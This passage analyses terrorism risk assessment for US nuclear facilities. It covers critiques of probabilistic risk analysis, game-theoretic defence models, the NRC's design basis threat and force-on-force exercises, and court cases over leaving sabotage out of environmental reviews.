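In Brown and Cox's main example, the attacker learns something the defender does not know. He can carry out attack A or attack B, but not both. Everyone agrees at the start that A has a 0.3 chance of success and B a 0.6 chance. Either attack would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can afford to reduce the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or the deaths from both to 200,000. The attacker cares only about success, so he picks whichever attack is more likely to work.

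If the attacker cannot find out anything more, he chooses B. Defending only B then saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), while splitting the defence saves 480,000 (0.6 × 800,000). The defender should therefore put everything into B, as a conventional PRA would recommend.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, perhaps by testing a device or bribing a guard. There is a 0.6 chance that he learns it will, and he goes ahead. There is a 0.4 chance that he learns it won't, and he switches to A, which succeeds 3 times in 10. Defending only B still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the defence saves

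0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

and is now the better choice. The defender's knowledge of the two attacks has not changed. His experts could be perfectly calibrated, meaning that things to which they give a 60 percent chance happen 60 percent of the time, and he would still waste lives by following their forecast that the attacker will choose B.

Research does not always matter this much. If the attacker can learn only that B's chance is 0.4 or 0.8, and that A's is 0.25 or 0.35, he will choose B whatever he finds, so the defender can go back to defending B alone.

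Brown and Cox also claim that the defender is safest when the attacker can research both attacks fully, because an attacker who learns that neither will work may give up. In their example, this is true only of the chance of an attempt. The chance of a successful attack is 0.6 without research and 0.72 if the attacker can check B. It stays at 0.72 if he can also check A, so the extra information only prevents attempts that would have failed.

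### Robust optimisation

The defender usually doesn't know what the attacker can find out. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, in which the analyst lists the sets of attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, rather than choosing one probability for each attack. The analyst then looks for the defence with the best worst case across this collection, which Brown and Cox call the uncertainty set.

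In the example, the attacker may be unable to do any research, able to check only B, or able to check both attacks. In the last case, Brown and Cox assume that he chooses A if both would work. The table shows the expected deaths remaining under each defence.

| Defence | No research | Can check B | Can check A and B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
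| All on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Splitting the defence has the lowest worst case, so robust optimisation selects it. But if the attacker cannot do any research, splitting leads to 60,000 extra expected deaths.

A supporter of PRA could reach the same answer by including the defender's probability, r, that the attacker can check B. Using only the first two columns, defending B alone saves 540,000 lives whether or not the attacker can check B, and splitting saves 480,000 + 96,000r, so splitting is better if r is above 0.625. An analyst can therefore include the attacker's research in a probabilistic model, and Brown and Cox do not deny this. They object to leaving it out, and they doubt that anyone has a sound basis for a number like r.

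Robust optimisation avoids estimating r, but the analyst still has to decide what belongs in the uncertainty set. If the attacker has a third option the defender never thought of, the split defence may do nothing against it. TEPCO had the same difficulty when it chose 5.7 metres as its worst-case tsunami height. But if the analyst includes every far-fetched possibility, the defender will spread the money too thinly.

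### When the records point the wrong way

The record of attacks on reactors is sparse, but more data would not necessarily settle the dispute over attack probabilities. Brown and Cox constructed a hypothetical case in which the defender has records of more than 2,000 attacks and still gets the answer wrong.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
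| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

The defender sees only the top row, so he concludes that he is four times as vulnerable to A as to B and strengthens his defences against A. The attackers know that they have two groups of members and that B is the easier attack for both. B has a lower overall success rate only because they have been sending their best people to carry out A. If the new defences push the attackers towards B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

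Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it can occur in equipment data too. A pump may have a poor record because it has the hardest job in the plant. However, an engineer's misreading of the table does not change the pump's job.

### The exchange of 2011

Ezell and a colleague replied in a letter to the journal that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know when they estimate the chance of an attack. They also complained that Brown and Cox had used toy examples without showing that their methods would work on a real problem. Brown and Cox answered in the same issue with *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011). They wrote that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have, and that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

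That logic is sound, but Ezell and colleagues had made the fairly modest claim that expected loss is a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. An invented example can show that the indicator sometimes misleads, but Brown and Cox would have needed evidence from real decisions to show that it usually does.

Brown and Cox did offer some evidence that experts forecast badly. They concluded from Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting that expert probabilities for the actions of other countries and leaders tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell had pointed to a Pentagon research programme for predicting international crises, which set a standard of 80 percent accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of the programme, which found that simple models could almost meet that standard by relying on what had happened in the previous period. Such models miss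 every conflict that starts or ends. Neither source is about terrorist attacks, but the second is a useful warning because a model of this kind would also miss the first attack on a new kind of target.

### Models that work out the attacker's choice

In the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment and Adding Risk Management*, the committee had proposed its own replacements for the event tree. The simplest was a decision tree drawn from the attacker's point of view. It still assigns probabilities to interception, equipment failure and American countermeasures, but wherever the attacker has a choice, it selects the branch with the highest expected damage.

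An invented example shows the difference. Agent X is easy to make and would kill 1,000 people, while agent Y is harder to make and would kill 5,000. Experts think a terrorist group would choose X with probability 0.9. The government can afford one vaccine, which would prevent 90 percent of the deaths from whichever agent it covers. The table gives the expected deaths in an attack.

| Vaccine bought | Experts' probabilities | Attacker who wants the most deaths | Attacker who always uses X |
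|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Against X | 590 | 5,000 | 100 |
| Against Y | 950 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Based on the experts' probabilities, the government should buy the vaccine against X. But if the attacker wants to kill as many people as possible, he will use Y, and that vaccine will be useless. The vaccine against Y makes him switch to X, which reduces deaths from 5,000 to 1,000.

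The committee also proposed a model with three moves. The defender chooses investments *d* that the attacker can see, the attacker chooses the attack *a* that will do the most damage, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever those investments have made available. The best investment is the solution to

min over *d* of max over *a* of [D(*d*, *a*) − M(*d*, *a*)]

where D is the expected damage before any response and M is the most that the response can reduce it. Brown, who sat on the committee, had helped to develop this approach from military models. The committee acknowledged that it is very conservative, because the defender prepares for the worst attack each time, but considered this good management.

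Game theory applies when the attacker cannot see the defender's choice, as when the government in the vaccine example keeps its purchase secret. The attacker can guarantee the most deaths on average by using X five times out of six and Y once. If he used Y more often, the government could lower that average by always buying the vaccine against Y, and if he used it less often, by always buying the one against X. The government's best policy is to buy the vaccine against X about 9 percent of the time. The expected deaths are then about 917, compared with 1,000 if the attacker knows it has bought the vaccine against Y.

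The calculation now produces the attacker's probability of choosing X, which is five in six. This happens to be close to the experts' 0.9, but it would change if the number of deaths or the effectiveness of a vaccine changed. In the committee's version of game theory, the analyst also draws the consequences at random many times and counts how often each decision is best, so that the analysis still accounts for a threat only slightly less serious than the worst one.

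Game theory can also cover defenders whose security depends on one another. The committee gave the example of Pan Am Flight 103, which terrorists destroyed in 1988 with a bomb in a suitcase they had checked onto a flight from Malta, where security was minimal. The suitcase passed through Frankfurt and London uninspected because each airport assumed that Malta had already inspected it. An analyst who studied only the security of passengers boarding in London would have missed the route the bomb took.

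### What the models assume about the attacker's aims

All these models must specify what the attacker wants. The committee assumed that he tries to maximise whatever the defender tries to minimise, and cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual in support. It considered this assumption safe because an attacker with different aims would do the defender less harm.

This is true of the worst case, but preparing for the wrong attacker can still lead to more deaths. In the last column of the vaccine table, the terrorists use X whatever the government does, because it is easy to make. The attack kills 1,000 people if the government has chosen the vaccine against Y, but only 100 if it has chosen the vaccine against X. To choose between the vaccines, the government needs some knowledge of real terrorists, which the experts also needed to give their probabilities.

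A January 2008 background note from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation raised a related concern about the DHS assessment. It quoted the director of the National Counterproliferation Center, who had told Congress in 2006 that the key questions were about actual adversaries' intentions and capabilities, and that looking only at technology could lead people to imagine unrealistic nightmare scenarios. This criticism applies at least as much to a model that always selects the most damaging attack.

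The committee suggested red teaming as a partial check, in which people who have studied the terrorists' culture and tactics play the attackers and try to win. Red teaming is fairly cheap and can reveal attacks that the modellers overlooked, but it does not by itself show how to divide a budget between defences.

None of the committee's models estimates how often attacks will occur, because the committee had recommended leaving that out. A government could use the models to decide which biological defence to buy first, but not to choose between germ detectors and flood barriers. Ezell and colleagues had a formula for that comparison, although the probability of attack they put into it was mostly guesswork. DHS promised in *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report on the 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* to adopt whatever was credible and substantiated in the committee's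 advice.

### The review of the nuclear weapons complex

Congress brought the question back to nuclear facilities when it directed the National Nuclear Security Administration to ask the National Academies for advice. The agency, part of the Department of Energy, guards American nuclear weapons and the material for making them. Its security costs had grown at an unsustainable rate after 2001, and Congress wanted to know whether PRA or other risk-based methods could help. A new committee answered in the National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems for the DOE Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2011).

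The committee advised against using PRA to design security for the complex "at this time". It found no comprehensive analytical basis for defining the strategies attackers might use or their chances of success. This objection is broader than the usual one, that nobody can estimate how often attacks will happen. If analysts can't estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, they are missing the vulnerability in the formula as well as the threat, so leaving out the frequency of attacks does not solve the problem.

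But the committee wanted to keep some of the tools associated with PRA. It recommended structured ways of thinking through what could go wrong and analyzing how the parts of a security system depend on each other. Both can help a manager decide where to spend money without estimating the probability of an attack. It also recommended more imaginative methods of devising attack scenarios, because it considered the existing range too narrow.

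In one recommendation that fits closely with Brown and Cox's argument, the committee told sites to track the information available to an adversary and use it to work out how he would most likely attack. A site that knows which of its procedures are public can narrow down what an attacker might have learned, although it will not know what he has found out in secret.

The committee did not think any risk method could determine how much the country should spend on nuclear security. It left the government to decide how much risk to accept, and advised the Department of Energy to talk to Congress about how the department manages the risk rather than how large the risk is.

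The public can read these recommendations, but the committee judged many of the findings behind them too sensitive to publish, and the full report is exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act. Outside readers therefore can't check how the committee tested PRA against the security of real sites, or whether the weaknesses it found would also apply to a commercial reactor.

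## The design basis threat at US nuclear plants

The NRC sets two versions of the design basis threat (DBT), the assumed attack that a plant must be ready for. The version for theft of nuclear material applies to certain fuel facilities, and the version for sabotage applies to those facilities and to power plants.

### The public description and the withheld details

Section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1) describes the design basis threat for sabotage. The attackers are dedicated, have military training and are willing to kill or be killed. They know enough about the plant to identify the equipment they need to reach, have automatic weapons and explosives, and may travel by land or water. They may attack as one group through one entry point, several groups through several entry points, a mixture of groups and individuals, or individuals at separate entry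 points, and the plant must be ready for all four. An employee may help them passively, by giving information, or actively, for example by disabling alarms or joining the attack. The plant must also defend against an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and water, and a cyber attack.

The design basis threat regulation contains no numbers. The NRC puts the details, such as specific weapons and ammunition, in separate documents that it shows only to people with clearance and a need to know. It also keeps secret the size of the vehicle bomb and the number of attackers, since attackers who knew that number could bring more people than the guards expected.

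When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) last revised the regulation, it showed drafts of the withheld documents to the states of New Jersey and Illinois and to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Some members of the public objected that this amounted to secret rulemaking, since the NRC could change the details later without telling anyone. The NRC replied in the final rule, *Design Basis Threat* (2007), that the public text contains everything a plant must legally do and that the withheld documents are only guidance. This is legally true, but an owner can't decide how many guards to hire from the words "multiple groups", and inspectors test the plant against the number in the withheld documents.

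### How the NRC chooses the assumed attackers

In 1967, when some people feared that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida, the Atomic Energy Commission ruled that plants need not defend themselves against an "enemy of the United States". The NRC kept this rule and issued the first DBT in the late 1970s. Edwin Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International in early 2010 that the DBT of the 1990s consisted of three attackers and an insider who gave them information but did not fight. The assumption behind it, he wrote, was that intelligence agencies would detect any larger conspiracy and that terrorists would not be willing to die. The NRC added a vehicle bomb after the World Trade Center was bombed in 1993 and somebody drove a vehicle into a nuclear plant site the same year.

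Nineteen suicidal attackers in four teams carried out the September 2001 attacks after the authorities failed to detect their plan. The NRC responded in April 2003 by ordering plants to prepare for more attackers, more kinds of weapons and a larger vehicle bomb. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to revise the regulation itself and consider 12 factors, including suicide attacks, large coordinated teams and help from several employees. The 2007 rule added waterborne bombs and cyber attacks, and replaced the phrases "several persons" and "small group" with a list of four ways of attacking. The rule's text was unchanged as of July 2026.

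*Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines the 2003 revision of the DBT. NRC staff trained in threat assessment review intelligence on terrorists worldwide and report to the commissioners twice a year. To decide whether a weapon or tactic belongs in the DBT, they ask which groups have used it, how often, and how easily others could obtain it. They also ask whether terrorists used it in a stable country or in a civil war, and against a guarded target or an open one. The GAO called the process generally logical, but it depends heavily on judgement because there is very little intelligence specifically about nuclear plants.

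To set the number of attackers, the staff analysed the size of the groups in hundreds of past attacks, including a few unusually large ones. They chose a number within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They rejected a larger number because a larger cell would be easier to detect before it struck.

Even counting past attackers requires deciding what counts as one group. One official US report for 2001 described the September 11 attacks as four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) treated them as one act by four teams. An analyst following the report would add four groups of four or five people to the statistics, while one following the FBI would add a single group of 19. The NRC considered both views but concluded that several cells would not necessarily attack the same plant.

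The NRC therefore uses data on terrorism only to estimate how large an attack would be if one took place. It also says explicitly that the DBT is not a worst case, because there is no limit to the attacks somebody could imagine. Like the 5.7-metre design tsunami at Fukushima, the DBT is a chosen limit that a real event could exceed.

### The chance that an attack succeeds

A plant's defences have three parts. Sensors, cameras and patrols detect the attackers, barriers delay them, and guards respond. Security engineers combine these into a probability of effectiveness:

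P(effective) = P(interruption) × P(neutralization)

Interruption means that guards confront the attackers before they finish their task, and neutralization means that the guards then stop them. The probability of neutralization is conditional on interruption, since guards who arrive too late can't prevent the damage.

P(interruption) is the chance of detecting the attackers while the guards still have time to intervene. Suppose attackers need eight minutes to get past the obstacles between the outer fence and the target, and the guards need five minutes to get into position. An alarm at the fence is early enough. If the fence sensor fails and the first alarm comes from a door three minutes from the target, the guards will be late even though they detected the attack. A barrier behind the last sensor may therefore help more than a second sensor.

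If the guards have a 0.9 chance of interrupting an attack and a 0.8 chance of then winning, the effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The attackers' chance of success, given that they attack, is therefore 0.28. This is a conditional risk, the kind that the reviewers of the bioterrorism assessment recommended.

Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations set no minimum value for this probability, but they require "high assurance" that the plant is protected. The NRC's *Alternative Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactors* (2024), a proposal for newer designs, notes that since 2016 the commissioners have treated this phrase as equivalent to "reasonable assurance" when deciding how strict to be. Whether 0.72 meets either standard is a matter of opinion.

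### What the missing attack frequency prevents

To turn the conditional figure into a risk per year, an analyst would multiply it by the frequency of attacks on the plant, *f*:

successful attacks per year = *f* × (1 − P(effective))

Nobody has a good estimate of *f*, the frequency of attacks, but some decisions don't depend on it. Suppose the owner can afford either better sensors, which raise the chance of interruption from 0.9 to 0.95, or better training, which raises the guards' chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.9. The sensors would reduce the attackers' chance of success from 0.28 to 0.24, and the training would reduce it to 0.19. Training would prevent more than twice as many successful attacks whether *f* is one attack a century or one in a million years, because *f* multiplies both results.

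The answer changes if the owner could instead spend the same money on a spare generator that reduces the frequency of accidental core damage by 0.000005 a year. The table shows how much each option reduces the yearly frequency of core damage, assuming every successful attack damages the core.

| Attacks on the plant per year | Better sensors | Better training | Spare generator |
|---|---|---|---|
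| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.0009 | 0.000005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000004 | 0.000009 | 0.000005 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000004 | 0.00000009 | 0.000005 |

Training is better than sensors in every row, but the generator is the worst choice in the top row, the second best in the middle row and by far the best in the bottom row.

The owner doesn't need an exact value of *f* to choose between training and the generator. Training is the better purchase if the plant can expect more than one attack in about 18,000 years (0.000005 divided by 0.09). If a successful attack does twice as much harm as an accident, the threshold is one in 36,000 years. An owner who is confident that the true rate is far above or below the threshold doesn't need to estimate it more precisely.

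The record of attacks does not provide that confidence. As calculated earlier, about 20,000 reactor-years without a successful attack are compatible with a rate of successful attacks of up to 0.00015 per reactor-year. If 28 percent of attempts at all those plants would have succeeded, the rate of attempts could be anything up to about one in 1,900 reactor-years, and the threshold is well within that range. The Nuclear Energy Institute put the industry's spending on security improvements between September 2001 and June 2004 at more than $1.2 billion. Without *f*, nobody can calculate whether spending that money on pumps would have saved more lives.

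Ranking security upgrades without *f* also requires that the upgrades don't change whether or where terrorists attack. Suppose a third of would-be attackers give up when they see the new sensors, while the training is invisible from outside. Successful attacks then fall to 0.16*f* with the sensors (two thirds of 0.24) and to 0.19*f* with the training, so the sensors are now the better choice. The analyst still doesn't need *f*, but does need the fraction of attackers the sensors deter, which is probably just as hard to estimate.

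If those attackers go to another plant instead of giving up, the country may be worse off. Suppose half of the attacks on the other plant would succeed. The diverted attackers would then succeed there at a rate of 0.17*f*, bringing the total for the two plants to 0.33*f*, compared with 0.28*f* if the first owner had done nothing. The first owner would still see a large improvement at his own plant. A national regulator can partly avoid this problem by holding every plant to the same DBT, as the NRC does.

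### Force-on-force exercises

The NRC tests the defences with force-on-force exercises, in which a professional team plays the attackers and tries to reach a complete target set. Both sides simulate gunfire with laser equipment, and controllers follow the participants to track what happens. At the time of the GAO review, an inspection typically included three mock attacks over three days. The NRC inspects each plant this way at least once every three years, compared with once every eight years before 2001. A plant that does badly has to correct the problem or put temporary measures in place before the inspectors leave.

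Before September 2001, nearly half the sites failed to stop a mock attack team of three from destroying a target set, according to Lyman, even though their managers knew the date months ahead. In 2008, guards failed to protect target sets twice in 24 inspections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, updated in January 2014, 11 of the NRC's 23 inspections in 2012, 22 of which were at power plants, found deficiencies, mostly of low significance, and in one exercise the mock attackers destroyed or damaged a complete target set.

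The improvement is probably real, because the failure rate fell from almost 50 percent to between 4 and 8 percent while the assumed attackers became stronger. But the results for any one plant are weak evidence of its security. A plant with an effectiveness of 0.72 would win three independent exercises 37 percent of the time (0.72³), so a plant with a clean inspection could still lose more than one real attack in four. The official result also does not distinguish narrow wins from easy ones. Lyman reported that the NRC staff had begun work in 2009 on a grading system that would account for the margin.

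The auditors watched three inspections at two sites and noticed several ways in which the exercises were easier for the guards than a real attack would be. The NRC gave sites 8 to 12 weeks' notice. The mock attacks usually began soon after the start of an agreed period, so the guards could guess when they would come. During one safety check, an employee made gestures that may have revealed that evening's targets. Because each exercise ended when the guards stopped the attackers, a plant with strong outer defences might never test its inner ones.

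At one of these sites, the mock attackers got inside the fence in all three exercises and reached their targets in two, although problems with the test left it unclear whether the guards had already stopped them. In two of the exercises, guards left their outer posts, and stopped covering the gap the attackers had made in the perimeter, once they had accounted for the number of attackers in the DBT. This was a reasonable way to win the exercise, but guards in a real attack would not know how many attackers were coming. The owner spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the guards defended the plant adequately when the NRC returned.

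This incident shows how the limit can affect the defence as well as the test. Guards who train against a known maximum may learn habits that only work below it. Because the mock attackers must also stay within the DBT, the exercises don't test how a plant would perform against stronger attackers. Two plants might have the same inspection record because each defeats the assumed attackers 90 percent of the time, even if, against a force one and a half times the size, one would win 80 percent of the time and the other only 30 percent.

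The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects guards to keep fighting a force stronger than the DBT, with "a graded reduction in effectiveness". This may well be right, since a fence also delays additional attackers, but an exercise within the DBT can't confirm it. In about 2006 the commissioners approved a partial remedy, a voluntary exercise against a stronger force for plants that had clearly won their first two exercises. But plants that volunteer after two clear wins are not a good sample of all plants, and the owners with the most reason to worry would not qualify.

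### Whether the limit describes the attackers or the guards

In April 2003 the NRC announced that the new DBT was the "largest reasonable threat" that a private guard force should have to defend against under existing law. This definition combines an estimate of what terrorists can do with a judgement about what a company's guards can do. Critics argue that the judgement about guards has replaced the estimate of the threat, and that the industry's concerns about cost influenced the result.

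GAO found some evidence for this. NRC staff sent a draft to the industry and other interested parties in January 2003 and collected their comments while still analysing the intelligence. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, partly because some sites did not have enough land to keep a vehicle far enough away. The staff reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed. The institute also objected to several weapons, and said that defending against one of them would cost each site $1 million to $7 million, plus up to $2 million a year. The staff removed some of these weapons.

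Despite industry objections, the staff kept in the threat a weapon that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s and an insider who joins in the violence. The institute had estimated that defending against such an insider would cost up to $8 million per site for equipment and $5 million a year for extra staff. The commissioners then removed that weapon and one other, and allowed plants to reduce the likelihood of a violent insider through background checks, drug tests and psychological evaluations.

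The commissioners' joint decision gave no reason for removing the two weapons, and their individual votes applied different criteria. One commissioner considered the weapons typical of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted that their use had become more likely but wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably defend against them. A third wanted to include both weapons and told the auditors that he thought defending against one of them was affordable. GAO agreed that the commissioners could consider what was reasonable to expect of private guards, but recommended that they adopt explicit criteria and that the staff who assess the threat stop collecting the industry's comments.

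GAO concluded that the process created the *appearance* of industry influence and raised the possibility that this influence had affected the analysis. Danielle Brian, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, went further, telling Congress in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* that the report detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence". The auditors had not established that the influence was inappropriate. They showed that several changes matched the industry's requests, as one would also expect if some of the objections were correct.

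The NRC told the auditors that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. It had collected comments during the analysis only to save time after the 2001 attacks, and had since gone back to finishing the analysis before collecting them. It later assigned a different branch to evaluate the industry's comments, according to a GAO follow-up. But it resisted explicit criteria because they would restrict the commissioners' judgement, and it considered the commissioners' written votes, which are not public, a sufficient explanation.

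In the 2007 rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied that cost had determined the DBT. A court had ruled in 1987 that the commission may not consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate. The commission acknowledged that cost could influence its guidance on how plants comply. Because the details of the assumed attackers are in secret guidance documents, outsiders cannot check whether those details reflect the threat assessment or considerations of cost.

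The Department of Energy has its own DBT for sites where sabotage could release radioactive material. Its officials used much the same intelligence as the NRC, but their DBT included weapons that the NRC had left out. GAO found the NRC's requirements generally less rigorous than the department's, even for comparable sites. The agencies evidently could not set the limit from intelligence about terrorists alone, and each had to make a policy choice.

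One commissioner had proposed making that choice more visible by keeping the larger vehicle bomb in the DBT and exempting sites without enough land. The DBT would then have stayed closer to the staff's original view of the threat, and the NRC would have had a list of the plants that could not meet it. The commissioners instead lowered the limit for every site, which allowed cramped sites to comply in full.

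Pressure to raise the limit continued after the rule. In January 2009 the NRC staff proposed giving the assumed attackers more capabilities, but the commissioners rejected it in a 2–2 vote, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. A year later the head of the NRC's security office acknowledged at a briefing that "it's possible we are not in the right place".

### Attack by aircraft

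Most of the public argument over the 2007 rule was about aircraft. Of 919 comments, about 820 supported surrounding reactors with a shield of steel beams and cables or a similar barrier. The NRC rejected the shield and left aircraft out of the DBT. Early reactor designers left out meteor strikes because they considered them too unlikely, but the NRC could not say that about aircraft attacks after 2001. It argued instead that shooting down an airliner takes military weapons that private guards don't have, so preventing such attacks is the job of the armed forces and airport security. "Beyond the design basis" therefore means something different in security than in accident analysis, because the excluded attack may be more likely than some that the DBT includes.

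This argument applies to shooting at the aircraft but not to strengthening the building, which an owner can do without weapons. The NRC responded that existing plants already had adequate ways to limit the damage. In 2002 it had ordered every plant to prepare to keep the fuel cool after losing large areas of the site to fire or explosion. It had also commissioned engineering studies of a few plants, which found that an impact was unlikely to both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health. The studies are secret, and Lyman quoted a former commissioner who recalled that industry officials, concerned about the results, had asked the agency to "cool it".

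In 2009 the NRC required the designers of new reactors to show that if a large airliner hit the plant, the core would stay cool or the containment would stay intact, and the spent fuel would remain safe. According to Lyman, the analysis for the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor showed that the aircraft would not break through the containment but would penetrate the building that housed a backup cooling system, so the designers added another source of water. They could find this weakness without knowing how often terrorists hijack aircraft. The extra water would also help after an accidental fire.

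The NRC says plant owners and the government share responsibility for defending against attacks beyond the DBT, but it has declined to draw a fixed line between their roles. The Department of Homeland Security reviewed security at all the plant sites between 2005 and 2007 and identified about 1,800 possible improvements, but it can only advise. In 2003 it had offered to pay for a floating barrier to protect the water intake at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. The owner turned down the offer, presumably to avoid maintenance costs, according to Lyman. The NRC did not intervene because the plant could meet the DBT without the barrier.

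## The lawsuits over leaving terrorism out of environmental reviews

Residents who think a plant's guards are too weak generally can't challenge the design basis threat when the plant applies for a licence, because the NRC does not hear objections to its own rules in licensing cases. Several groups turned to environmental law instead. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires a federal agency to describe the significant environmental effects of a major decision, such as licensing a reactor, before making it. The law is meant to make officials consider foreseeable harm and to let the public see that they did, but it does not require any particular decision.

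Agencies may leave "remote and speculative" effects out of environmental reviews. The groups argued that a terrorist attack did not fit that description. The NRC gave several reasons for disagreeing, including that nobody could calculate the probability of an attack.

### Limerick and the missing method

The Limerick plant is 25 miles from Philadelphia. Before the NRC licensed its first reactor in 1985, the owner carried out a PRA that covered fires and earthquakes, and changed the design in several places because of what it found. The PRA did not cover sabotage. In the environmental statement, the NRC's staff wrote that analyzing the risk of sabotage was beyond the state of the art, but judged that the extra risk was within the uncertainties of the accident estimates.

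A citizens' group, Limerick Ecology Action, asked the agency to consider sabotage. A licensing board refused, noting that the commission had excluded sabotage from its safety goals. An appeal board agreed with the licensing board in 1985, adding that it knew of no principles for predicting sabotage the way one predicts the next high tide.

The group appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court whose region includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and lost. In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, Becker (1989) wrote for the majority that the group should have offered a method or theory for analysing sabotage meaningfully. The group's main evidence came from an expert who had counted at least 11 acts of sabotage by insiders between 1971 and 1981 and thought analysts could base their work on those. The NRC's boards had found this insufficient, and the court deferred to them on this technical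 question.

Becker limited the ruling in a footnote, writing that an agency can't escape a review merely by asserting that it is unable to quantify a risk. He approved of a licensing board's decision to consider psychological stress in a dispute over restarting Three Mile Island. The board had agreed to consider it because opponents of the restart had shown that it could be assessed, and the NRC's staff had conceded that others were already trying to quantify it.

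By 1989 Andrews and colleagues had tried to quantify sabotage too. They published their core melt frequencies in January 1986, in a study for the NRC itself. The study came out after the appeal board's decision, and its figures might have been little help to the group because the team was cautious about them.

Judge Anthony Scirica dissented on this issue. He pointed out that "remote" means far removed, while "speculative" means hard to demonstrate or analyse, and he read the earlier cases as allowing agencies to omit only effects that were both. The NRC had claimed that sabotage was hard to analyse but had never found it unlikely, and its own rules required every plant to guard against it. Scirica also thought that the agency, not the citizens' group, should have to prove that no method existed for analysing sabotage. In 1983 the NRC had suggested using assumed scenarios and expert judgement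 where data were scarce, and had given sabotage and earthquakes as examples.

The staff's remark about uncertainties was the only thing anyone at the NRC had said about the size of the risk at Limerick, and it was a weak argument. Suppose the estimated frequency of core damage from accidents is 0.00005 a year, and the true value could be anywhere from 0.00001 to 0.00025. If sabotage adds 0.0001 a year, the new total of 0.00015 is still inside that range. But the central estimate has tripled, and the range has moved up to between 0.00011 and 0.00035. Rasmussen's team had made a similar argument about the Browns Ferry fire, but only after calculating how much the fire added to the risk. The NRC staff had no figure for sabotage at Limerick to compare with the uncertainty.

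### The four rulings of December 2002

After September 2001, opponents of several nuclear projects raised terrorism again. On 18 December 2002, the NRC's commissioners decided four of these cases, which concerned a proposed store for spent fuel in Utah, a fuel factory at Savannah River, the Millstone plant, and the McGuire and Catawba plants. In the Savannah River case, a licensing board had agreed to hear a claim about terrorist attacks, and the commissioners reversed that decision.

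The NRC's *In the Matter of Private Fuel Storage L.L.C* (2002) sets out the commissioners' reasoning in the Utah case. The state wanted them to assume that terrorists would fly a loaded jumbo jet into the store and to work out the consequences, but had not asked them to estimate how likely an attack was. Utah was therefore asking for part of a conditional risk analysis, which the NRC already relied on when it tested guards against an assumed attack.

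The commissioners refused for four reasons:

- An attack was too far removed from the decision to license the store.
- Nobody could determine the risk.
- The law no longer required agencies to analyse worst cases.
- Public hearings on a plant's weak points could help terrorists.

To support the second reason, they contrasted terrorism with earthquakes and storms, which are tied to particular places and leave geological and weather records. They knew of no comparable way to predict an attack on a particular facility. The difference is real, because attacks leave no physical record like the deposits from the 869 tsunami.

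The commissioners said that even a qualitative assessment of the likelihood would be highly speculative, but then they offered one. They guessed that the probability of a jumbo jet causing a catastrophe at the store was "minuscule", because airport security had improved, the site was in a remote desert, the casks were strong, and terrorists had more inviting targets. These reasons are sensible, and an environmental review could have examined them.

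The NRC argued more convincingly that if the mere possibility of an attack were enough to require a review, agencies would have to study terrorism before approving every highway, dam and bridge. Agencies do need some way to limit the work. But if the commissioners could judge that a storage site in the desert was a poor target, they could presumably also judge which facilities were attractive targets and limit the reviews to those.

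### The fuel store at Diablo Canyon

In December 2001 Pacific Gas and Electric applied to build a store for up to 140 casks of spent fuel beside its two reactors at Diablo Canyon, on the California coast. The company expected to run out of existing storage space in 2006. The local group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, the Sierra Club and a resident asked for a hearing on the environmental effects of an attack. The NRC denied the request for the reasons it had given in the Utah case.

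The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, found all four reasons inadequate. Thomas (2006), writing for the court in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, rejected the argument about the missing probability because the NRC could study likely methods of attack, the facility's weak points and the possible releases without that number. He quoted Scirica's dissent in support. He also doubted that the risk was unquantifiable, citing the Department of Homeland Security's national alert system and a commercial index of terrorism. That evidence is weak, because a national alert level doesn't give the frequency of attacks on one fuel store, but his main argument did not depend on it.

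Thomas found it hard to reconcile the NRC's claim that attacks were a remote possibility with its "top to bottom" security review to prevent them. The two are less contradictory than he suggested, since it can be reasonable to guard against a very unlikely event if the harm would be great enough. But that reasoning requires an agency to consider the harm, which the NRC was declining to do in its environmental review. The NRC had also failed to answer the groups' claim that the new storage facility would make Diablo Canyon a more likely target.

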